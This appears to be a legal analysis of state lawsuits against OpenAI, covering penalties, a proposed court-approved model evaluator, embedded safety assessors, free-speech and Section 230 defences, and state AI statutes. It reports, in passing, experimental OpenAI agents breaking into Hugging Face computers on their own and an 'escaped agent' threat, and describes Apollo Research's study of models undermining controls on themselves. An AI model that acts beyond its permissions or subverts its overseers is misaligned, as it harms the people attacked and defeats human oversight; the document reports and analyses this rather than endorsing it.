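A penalty of $10 billion would be about 0.7% of OpenAI's value as Texas gives it. But OpenAI cannot spend that value, which is what investors would pay for its shares. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's finance chief put its revenue at over $20 billion a year. Revenue has presumably grown since, but at that rate the $10 billion penalty would take about six months' revenue from a company that has mostly run at a loss, and the $2 million penalty would take less than an hour's.

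Most awards and settlements against technology companies have fallen between these extremes. Texas's $1.4 billion facial recognition settlement with Meta was the largest that a single state had obtained as of March 2025, according to *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025). At the DTPA's maximum of $10,000 per violation, that would equal 140,000 violations. New Mexico's $375 million jury verdict against Meta, at $5,000 per violation, implies 75,000. The main exception is New Mexico's separate case against Meta about privacy and content moderation, in which a judge ordered the company in October to pay the state $25 billion, according to Scripps News.

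The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Johnson & Johnson argued that its penalty in the mesh case was excessive and lost, partly because the penalty was under 1% of its net worth. By that measure, a court might uphold even a $10 billion penalty against OpenAI, although the company would point to its losses.

OpenAI cannot avoid penalties for past conduct by fixing ChatGPT now. Texas had brought a DTPA case over fundraising for legislators who left the state to block a vote. In October 2025 the Texas Attorney General (2025) told an appeals court that the state no longer needed an injunction because the legislators had returned, but the state kept its claim for penalties.

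### The evaluator that Texas wants

Under Texas's proposed order on new models, OpenAI would have to submit each finished model to an outside evaluator and wait for approval before offering it to anyone in the state.

It is unclear who would choose the evaluator. Klibanoff calls the evaluator "court-appointed", but the petition, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, asks only for one "approved by the Court", which would allow someone else to propose the name. OpenAI might pick a firm that wanted more work from AI companies, while letting Paxton's successor choose would give the attorney general influence over which models Texans could use. The judge could ask both sides for nominees, but few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model, and several of them already work with OpenAI.

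The petition's quoted wording also sets no standard for approval. The evaluator has to review the model's "safety guardrails", but one evaluator might reject a model that gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations while another approved it. A standard based on Texas's own allegations would be easier to defend. For example, the evaluator could pose as a 13-year-old in several thousand test conversations and measure how often the model gave instructions for self-harm. The judge could set the maximum acceptable rate in advance. This test would not show whether the model might break out of a sandbox, but Texas's two counts do not obviously cover that separate danger.

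If the evaluator refused, OpenAI could change the model and resubmit it, or ask the judge to overrule the refusal. The judge would need to keep the final decision. Texas's rules let a judge appoint a master (an outsider who helps with part of a case) only in exceptional cases. In 1991, the state's Supreme Court held that complexity alone did not make a case exceptional. An evaluator with a veto would have more power than most masters.

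If OpenAI instead released the model without approval, the DTPA would allow a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of an injunction, capped at $50,000 in total. The usual maximum fine for contempt of court in Texas is $500. OpenAI could easily pay both, but its executives would face a more serious threat, because a judge can impose up to six months in jail on a person who deliberately disobeys an order. Texas could also sue again for ordinary penalties if OpenAI made new misleading claims about the model.

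A temporary order would last until the trial, and a permanent one would have no fixed end unless the judge set one. Either side could ask the judge to modify the order if circumstances changed. Because the product changes every few weeks, Texans could fall several versions behind users elsewhere if each review took two months, and they would miss any safety improvements in the meantime.

Keeping a model out of one state is technically feasible. OpenAI could use billing addresses, phone locations and internet addresses to identify Texas users and give them an older model. It blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator intervened, and Pornhub has blocked visitors from Texas since 2024 because of the state's age verification law. Some people would get around the block with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. Business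 customers would be harder to handle, because a company in Ohio may build OpenAI's model into software that it sells to a hospital in Dallas. A court order would need to specify whether that hospital counts as a Texas user.

### Court monitors in other industries

Judges have often used outsiders to check that a company obeys an order, but they have seldom given them a veto over new products.

| Overseer | How chosen | Main job | Power to stop a product or factory |
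|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's technical committee, 2002 to 2011 | One member by each side, the third by those two | Inspecting source code and looking into complaints | No |
| Apple's monitor in an e-books case, 2013 to 2015 | By the judge | Reviewing antitrust policies and staff training | No |
| The expert at McNeil, a drug manufacturer, from 2011 | By the company | Checking factories against federal manufacturing rules | Yes, together with the Food and Drug Administration |
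| Texas's proposed evaluator | With the court's approval | Reviewing a new model's safeguards | Yes |

The Microsoft committee is an encouraging example for Texas because its members could examine complicated software that the company wanted to keep secret. But Microsoft had agreed to the committee in a settlement. A court imposed a monitor on Apple after a trial, and Apple fought him from the beginning. It objected that he had charged over $138,000 for his first two weeks and was investigating matters outside his job. An appeals court refused to remove him, but OpenAI would probably resist an evaluator at least as hard as Apple resisted its monitor.

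McNeil, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, is the closest match. It had recalled children's medicines and closed a factory in Pennsylvania, and it agreed to keep the factory closed until an independent expert had certified it and the Food and Drug Administration was satisfied. Detailed federal manufacturing rules and a specialised agency backed that arrangement, but the evaluator in the Collin County case would have neither.

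### The assessors already inside OpenAI

OpenAI has agreed to some outside scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published the day California sued, names four assessors: the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofits METR and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They get access to internal information that outside testers usually lack, but the published terms do not let them block a release.

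Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they get more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

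Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the July attack came from experimental models. But the unredacted findings will go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, so an assessor could indirectly help stop a dangerous model if the committee chose to act.

Apollo Research has more time and will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can publicly explain the limits of its work. That work is relevant to California's and Florida's worries about agents. Texas is more concerned with what ChatGPT tells a suicidal teenager, and neither Apollo Research nor Transluce has described a plan to test that.

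Altman pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as OpenAI's employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the company's commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concluded that the agreements do not meet the pledge, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them.

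Voluntary assessment also gives the company more say over timing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a safety claim was false, because consumers would keep relying on the claim in the meantime.

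### How far an order can reach

An injunction has to fit the violation the state proves. The DTPA authorises orders to restrain and prevent violations, and Texas courts generally will not forbid lawful conduct if they can separate it from unlawful conduct. If Texas proved only that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability, a court would most naturally order the company to stop exaggerating it. To get an order covering every future model, Texas would also need evidence that a narrower order would not prevent further deception.

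Texas's court rules also require the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so that the defendant can tell what to avoid. A safety order can fail this test. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonable" data security programme. The court found that the order did not specify what LabMD had to do, so a judge could not have enforced it without deciding what counted as reasonable.

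Texas's evaluator partly avoids this problem, because a judge could easily tell whether OpenAI had obeyed an order to release no model without approval. But the decision to approve a model could be just as open-ended as the order against LabMD. Idaho's requests in its October suit also vary in clarity. According to Radar Digital, the state wants tests of advanced models kept within "secure environments", a phrase that needs a definition. It also wants OpenAI to report incidents in which AI systems exceed their controls or access resources without permission, which would be much easier for a judge to write into an order.

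Geography is another limit. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Most of the pork came from other states, so farmers there would have to change their methods or give up the California market. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their challenge and rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.

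The ruling helps Texas because the order it seeks would apply to models offered to Texans. OpenAI could still release the same model in Oklahoma, just as a farmer could still sell the banned pork there. Florida's September request is harder to defend because it would restrict development in San Francisco. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that a state goes too far when it directly regulates transactions that have no connection to that state. Florida can answer that an escaped agent could attack computers in Florida from anywhere, but it would need evidence of that danger.

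Penalties have a similar limit. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales practices in other states where those practices were lawful. Texas should therefore count only violations that involve Texans, not violations that involve any of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT worldwide.

### What a settlement might contain

Most state cases against large companies settle, so the parties may write the orders themselves. A typical settlement combines a payment with specific changes to the product or its marketing, regular reports, and sometimes an outside monitor. The company usually denies wrongdoing, and the state gives up the claims the agreement covers. Meta's August settlement followed this pattern and included default time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor.

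In 2022 the e-cigarette company Juul agreed to pay more than 30 states $438.5 million over six to ten years. It also agreed not to show anyone under 35 in its marketing or to pay influencers to promote its products. A state can check terms like these by looking at the advertisements. Similarly checkable terms for OpenAI would be a verified link between a parent's account and a child's, a fixed rule for what ChatGPT does when a user mentions suicide, and a deadline for notifying the victims of an escaped agent.

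A settlement can also include terms that a judge might refuse to order. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that a consent decree may provide more than a court could have awarded after a trial, as long as it stays within the general scope of the case. OpenAI could therefore agree to outside review of new models even if Texas had little chance of winning that requirement in court.

Texas could start from the November agreements by asking OpenAI to make them permanent, allow publication of findings about internal models, and hold back a release until the assessors had reported. OpenAI might accept these terms more readily than a veto over releases, because it would still make the final decision. The states would gain a promise that a judge could enforce, replacing a pilot that lasts only six weeks for Transluce.

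## How OpenAI can defend itself

OpenAI's only reported court argument against the four states by early December was that Florida's count on children's data raised a federal question. Judge Cannon rejected it when she sent the case back to state court. OpenAI's other defences are easier to see in private suits over ChatGPT, many of which one San Francisco court is handling together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists twelve coordinated cases in February. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Judges may therefore rule on most of these defences in private suits first.

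| Defence | OpenAI's use of it so far | State suit most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Evidently raised against the widow of a Florida State University victim | Florida on its injury counts, Texas on its proposed orders |
| Section 230 | Listed in its answer to the Raine family | Florida, but only slightly |
| Sales talk | None reported | Texas |
| The user's own choice | Argued against the widow and the Raine family | Florida |
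| Preemption by COPPA | Cited COPPA to move Florida's case to federal court | Florida, on one count |
| Being singled out | Public statements only | None |

### Whether ChatGPT's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment restricts lawsuits as well as statutes, because an award of damages can punish speech as effectively as a ban. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's replies are speech and that the states want to penalise the company for their content. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two doctrines. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Companies also have a right of editorial control, which the Supreme Court recognised for social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and Barthold extends it to a developer's choice of training data and guardrails. (Barthold has since joined NetChoice, the technology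 trade association in that case.)

The fullest ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. The U.S. District Court (2025) in Orlando let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what they had in common. Conway also cited Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

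The mother's lawyer, Meetali Jain, told MLex that a chatbot's words lack the expressive intent of a book or a song. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who is speaking. He seems right as far as readers are concerned, because someone who asks ChatGPT about abortion law receives information whether or not anyone intended each sentence. If the replies had no protection, a state could also dictate their politics. Branum, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders.

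No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that she refused to let the company appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The other main ruling came from a Georgia court in the same month as Conway's. ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She applied the Supreme Court's rule that a public figure suing for defamation must prove the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that this treats the output much like a publisher's speech, although Cason never decided whether it was.

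The next ruling may come from the federal court in Tallahassee. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the university shooting, sued eleven OpenAI entities and the accused gunman. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in September. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) suggests that the families' suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could also settle whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI.

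Even if courts decide that the replies are speech, OpenAI could still lose, because the law punishes some speech. Older cases support both sides. Character Technologies cited failed suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms had no duty to check the book's accuracy, after two people who relied on it needed liver transplants. That ruling may help OpenAI more with the bad drug advice that Sam Nelson allegedly received. But in 1997, an appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede that, but ChatGPT, unlike a song or a reference book, can answer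 a user's questions about his own plans.

The states have a good answer if OpenAI raises the First Amendment against their deception counts, because it does not protect misleading advertising. In 2003 the Supreme Court let Illinois's attorney general sue professional fundraisers for misleading donors, even though charitable appeals are protected speech. OpenAI's promises to parents get no more protection than the fundraisers' statements did. Texas's claim that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human feelings is more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense, because it concerns ChatGPT's replies. Judge Conway let a similar claim about Character.AI's characters go ahead under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Goldman objects that the characters' statements were content or gameplay, not marketing.

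A free speech defense is a greater threat to Florida's negligence and product counts. The state can reduce that threat by focusing on design, as Conway allowed. Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument that a missing age check can never be a defect, because the government cannot constitutionally require one, is now weaker. In June 2025, the month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The decision means that such requirements are not always unconstitutional, though it does not justify age checks for homework help.

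### Free speech and the orders Texas wants

Texas's proposed ban on minors would face *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (Calvert, 2026) calls Justice Scalia's opinion a "formidable bulwark" against lawmakers and litigators who would weaken protection for new media. Texas's ban is broader than California's, which covered only one kind of game, because it would keep teenagers from everything ChatGPT might tell them, including help with algebra. Florida asked for the same ban in September and would face the same precedent.

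A ban would also affect people who have no lawyer in the case. In April 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to cut off one mentally ill and dangerous user for three weeks at the request of someone suing the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises the question of whether it matters that the user was not a party and so could not assert his own free speech rights. That order rested on evidence about one person, whereas Texas is asking a judge to exclude every minor in the state, most of whom have done nothing dangerous.

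Requiring an outside evaluator's approval before a model's release raises a separate problem. If a model's output is speech, the requirement resembles a licence to publish, which American courts distrust more than punishment after publication. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before their release. It held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, act quickly and submit to prompt review by a judge. As Smalley and Bot Mutiny report it, the order Texas has requested sets no deadline for the evaluator and does not place the burden of proof on the state. Texas could fix both defects by redrafting the order. It could also argue that the evaluator would test a product for danger, not censor ideas. That argument is more convincing if the evaluator checks for self-harm instructions than if it reviews the model's answers in general.

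OpenAI's First Amendment defense is weakest against California. Breaking into a computer is not protected expression, and Bonta can challenge OpenAI's assurances about testing as ordinary misleading statements. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, told a panel recorded in September by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that there is "no extreme answer", because some of what developers do is expressive and some is not. On that view, courts would have to examine each claim in the four suits separately.

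### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

OpenAI listed section 230 among its defences in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family. Since the section covers only content that other people provide, the company would have to argue that ChatGPT's text comes from the people who wrote the training data or the user who typed the prompt. It took a similar position in the Walters case, where it called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use that make users responsible for the output, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*.

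That argument might fit a person who dictates a letter and asks ChatGPT to polish it, but not a teenager who asks whether two drugs are safe together, because ChatGPT supplies the answer. The act also removes protection from anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Joshi anticipated the defence in her complaint, arguing that OpenAI created and trained the model and runs it as an active conversational product, not a passive platform, as News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) reports. The states can make the same argument and quote Altman, who told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think section 230 was the right framework for his company's technology.

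Courts have said little about how section 230 applies to chatbots, but rulings in related areas mostly favour the states. In *Bouck*, a case against Meta, a judge let claims proceed on the theory that the company's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge had to accept the allegations as true and that the ruling binds no other court.

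Social media companies have also been losing with the section 230 defence in California's state courts. One judge rejected it in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Another tentatively rejected it in February 2026 in California's own suit against TikTok (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*). In March a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction. Her lawyers had avoided section 230 by suing over the design of the apps rather than the posts, as Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains. OpenAI's claim to protection is weaker than those companies' because they were carrying other people's videos, while OpenAI's own program wrote the text.

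Section 230 may still give OpenAI some protection where ChatGPT's search feature reproduces a passage from someone else's website. This could remove a few examples from Florida's case but would not end it. Section 230 is nearly irrelevant to California's main allegations, since holding OpenAI liable for its agents breaking into a server does not treat it as a publisher.

The defence also conflicts with Barthold's theory of editorial control. The more OpenAI insists that ChatGPT's replies express the company's own choices, the harder it is to attribute them to others. American courts let a defendant plead inconsistent defences, but a judge is likely to notice the conflict. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies emphasised its users' right to receive speech partly to avoid saying who the publisher was, and OpenAI may do the same.

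### Promises of safety as sales talk

Courts call a claim too vague to be proved true or false puffery, and a company can usually make such claims freely. In 2000 a federal appeals court covering Texas considered the pizza chain Papa John's and its slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." It held that the slogan alone was opinion, because nobody can measure better pizza. Yet the court also found that the slogan had become misleading once the company used it beside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. (Papa John's still won, because its rival had not shown that the comparisons affected anyone's purchase.)

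Safety is easier to measure than taste. In 2015 a federal judge in San Francisco let taxi companies sue Uber over its claim to offer the "safest rides on the road", because a customer could take it to mean that Uber was measurably safer than a taxi. The next year Uber agreed to pay up to $25 million to settle a suit that the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles had brought under California's UCL over its statements about background checks on drivers.

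The table applies the distinction to some of the statements in the states' cases.

| OpenAI's statement | Whose case | Could evidence prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Florida | Hardly, unless OpenAI ignored safety altogether |
| GPT-5 is like a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Florida | Probably not; most people would hear a boast |
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | Arizona and the states that sued with it | Perhaps, if OpenAI's own tests showed frequent errors on ordinary questions |
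| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Florida | Partly, by testing what a new teenage account allows |
| An age rating of 12+ or 13+ | Arizona and the states that sued with it | Yes, by comparing replies with the rating's criteria |
| Continuous monitoring of models in testing | California | Yes, from staff records and computer logs |

The states can answer that an opinion may still mislead. In a 2015 securities case, the Supreme Court held that investors may have a claim if a company gives an opinion but leaves out facts that undermine its basis. That case did not concern consumers, but the reasoning would help Florida if staff did tell Altman, before he called GPT-4o safe, that it needed more testing.

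OpenAI can also argue that it warned people. In the Walters case, Judge Cason gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings to the journalist who had asked about the lawsuit, and found that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the reply as fact. That ruling helps OpenAI more against claims about reliability than against claims about self-harm, because a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not warn a parent that it might help a child write a suicide note.

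Texas has the most to lose if OpenAI argues that its promises were sales talk. If the judge agrees about most of them, the DTPA count would depend on what the company failed to disclose. Arizona can respond with its test of the least sophisticated reader, who is more likely to take a slogan literally. California's case should survive this defence most easily because OpenAI described its precautions in detail.

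### When a user chooses to act

OpenAI has argued this defence more fully than any other. In its motion to dismiss Joshi's case, it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Raine case, it told the court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that showed no obvious murderous intent.

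American law often treats a deliberate crime or suicide as the responsibility of the person who commits it. Conway accepted this as the starting point in *Garcia*. Florida law can make someone who takes custody of a person responsible for preventing that person's suicide. The mother conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of her son. She relied instead on its control over the chatbot, but cited no authority for that argument. Florida law also requires anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk to others to take reasonable care to reduce it. Conway held that releasing the app had created such a risk, given the allegations that the company knew about it.

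Florida can use that reasoning on its negligence counts. The question would then be how much OpenAI could foresee. It surely knew that some users would be suicidal, because it later estimated how many. It had less reason to expect a particular shooting. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports Joshi's view that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. Such a system would have to pick out the few dangerous people among the many who ask about guns or busy buildings, and it would report some innocent people. OpenAI's claim of ignorance is much weaker for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because it had already banned the shooter's account, but Florida cannot collect damages for deaths in Canada.

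OpenAI can also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely because Islamic State used its service like everyone else. Conway thought Google's position in *Garcia* was different, because Google had allegedly tailored computing services to Character Technologies' needs. ChatGPT is open to everyone, as Twitter was, but its replies are specific to the person asking, and Twitter did not itself tell users how to operate a gun.

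If Florida proves negligence, OpenAI may not be able to shift much of the damages to the gunman. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a store accused of poor security reduce its share of the damages by blaming an unknown man who had shot a customer in the car park. Legislators changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but the change does not mention software.

On the failure-to-warn count, OpenAI can argue that a warning would have made no difference. Florida courts reject failure-to-warn claims if the user never read the existing warnings. In *Garcia*, the mother only had to allege, at the first stage of the case, that she would have blocked the app had she known of its dangers. Florida will eventually need parents to testify to the same about ChatGPT.

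The defence does little to weaken the cases brought by Texas, Arizona and California. Texas and Arizona can win penalties for deception without proving that ChatGPT caused a death, although OpenAI will use the argument to make the incidents look less serious. In California's case, no user decided to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has said its technology acted on its own, but American law does not allow an AI agent to be held liable in the company's place.

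No trial has yet tested OpenAI's version of the argument. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, and the representative of his estate is suing in federal court, blaming ChatGPT for deepening his delusions. In April 2026 a judge decided only that the suit could continue alongside a similar case in state court, Courthouse News reported.

### Preemption of the children's data claim

COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its own treatment of children's data. OpenAI could argue that Florida's fourth count seeks to do this, and that Florida has avoided the specific way Congress gave states to enforce COPPA, which is to sue in federal court. Cannon's remand ruling left this defence open.

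Florida can reply that there is no inconsistency because it is enforcing the same rule as COPPA. A federal appeals court in California accepted that argument in 2022, when children sued Google under state law over data that YouTube had collected. It held that a state may add its own remedy for conduct COPPA already forbids. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, later supported that reading. The decision does not bind Florida's courts, but it is the best guide available.

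The preemption defence is still useful to OpenAI because it limits what Florida can claim. If Florida asks a judge to punish OpenAI because it *should* have known that a user was under 13, the state goes beyond COPPA's actual-knowledge rule and strengthens the argument for preemption. Texas's SCOPE Act count is less vulnerable to this defence when it concerns teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA does not cover. California makes no such claim.

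### Whether singling out OpenAI matters

OpenAI has responded to Texas, Florida and California by saying, in different ways, that rules for AI should apply to the whole industry. That is a very weak reason to dismiss a lawsuit. In 1958 a car parts manufacturer wanted the Federal Trade Commission to suspend an order against it until competitors faced the same restrictions, and the Supreme Court left that decision to the commission. An attorney general has similar discretion, since a state can rarely afford to sue every company at once.

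The Constitution forbids selective enforcement for reasons such as race, religion or a person's speech. The defendant has to show both that the state spared others in a similar position and that it acted for the forbidden reason. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped Paxton from investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because he had probably been retaliating for its reporting on Musk's platform X. OpenAI would need comparable evidence that Paxton sued to punish it for its speech. Nobody has reported such evidence, and Paxton's friendly relations with Musk are not enough.

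The factual side of the complaint is also only partly true. All four attorneys general have taken on other technology companies, and at least three have acted against other AI developers:

- Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in 2024, investigated Character.AI that year, and in 2025 opened investigations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and of Meta's tool for building chatbots. It had taken no action over Grok when Klibanoff wrote in October.
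- California opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026 and ordered Musk's company xAI to stop producing sexual deepfakes.
- Arizona announced its own investigation of Grok the same month.
- Florida appears to have the thinnest record on AI. Its other large technology suits, such as those against Meta and Snap, mainly concern social media.

None of these actions is as ambitious as the suits against OpenAI, but that may reflect the number of people who use ChatGPT and the scale of the July attack more than any hostility to the company. Bonta's answer is that he is applying ordinary law. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," Barmann quotes him as saying when he sued, and he added that companies must not build or test dangerous things without safeguards. That answer works well for a rule against lying or careless testing, which already binds OpenAI's rivals, but less well for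 the outside evaluator Texas wants, because no existing law makes Google or Anthropic wait for one.

The argument has more political force. According to Barmann, a broad AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported was still before Congress when California sued. OpenAI can tell legislators that it wants rules but is being sued instead. It can also use the argument in settlement talks. A settlement cannot bind companies that did not sign it, but OpenAI could ask a state to seek the same terms from its competitors.

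## What the suits mean for state oversight of frontier AI companies

Apart from Texas's SCOPE Act, the state laws behind the four suits are decades older than ChatGPT. California, New York and Texas have passed AI-specific statutes that their attorneys general can enforce. Those statutes have so far played almost no part in the cases against OpenAI, so the suits test how well a state can supervise an AI developer with general laws.

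### The laws written for AI

| Law | Main rules | Highest penalty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
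| Texas's TRAIGA | Do not develop or offer AI that is meant to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other bans | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot fix | 1 January 2026 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and set up a working group instead. The group's March 2025 report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

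The act's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But each company writes its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

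The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the act at least three times this year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document has no category for loss of control.

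This allegation is much easier to check than a claim that ChatGPT is unsafe, because anyone can search the published documents for the tiers. But three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, a little over an hour's revenue at the end of 2025.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The version they first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. On 17 November, about six weeks before the act takes effect, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce it. The unit will also provide technical expertise for her office's other investigations, Crowell & Moring reported.

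The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) applies to AI systems generally, not just frontier models. The original bill was much broader and would have required companies to assess the risks of AI used in important decisions. The legislature narrowed it to a list of bans, most of which depend on what the developer intended.

### Why Texas and California used older laws

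TRAIGA seems a poor basis for Texas's suit. It forbids AI that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide or violence, so Texas would have to prove that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to do this. Because the company trains its models to discourage self-harm, even very poor safeguards would look like carelessness rather than intent. The act also protects a developer when someone else misuses its system, and it took effect after Sam Nelson's death and the Florida State University shooting.

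TRAIGA's procedure would also have favoured OpenAI. Paxton would have had to notify the company and wait 60 days, and OpenAI could have avoided a suit by fixing the problem. Under the DTPA, the state normally has to contact a company only seven days before suing, and the company cannot avoid the case by stopping in that time. The DTPA's maximum penalty is much lower, but Texas has a far better chance of winning it.

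California's choice is harder to explain because SB 53 regulates frontier developers. The first page of the complaint does not list the act, so Bonta does not appear to be seeking its penalties.

One reason may be that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The reporting duty mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury or make a catastrophe more likely. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed the attack though SB 53 did not require it to.

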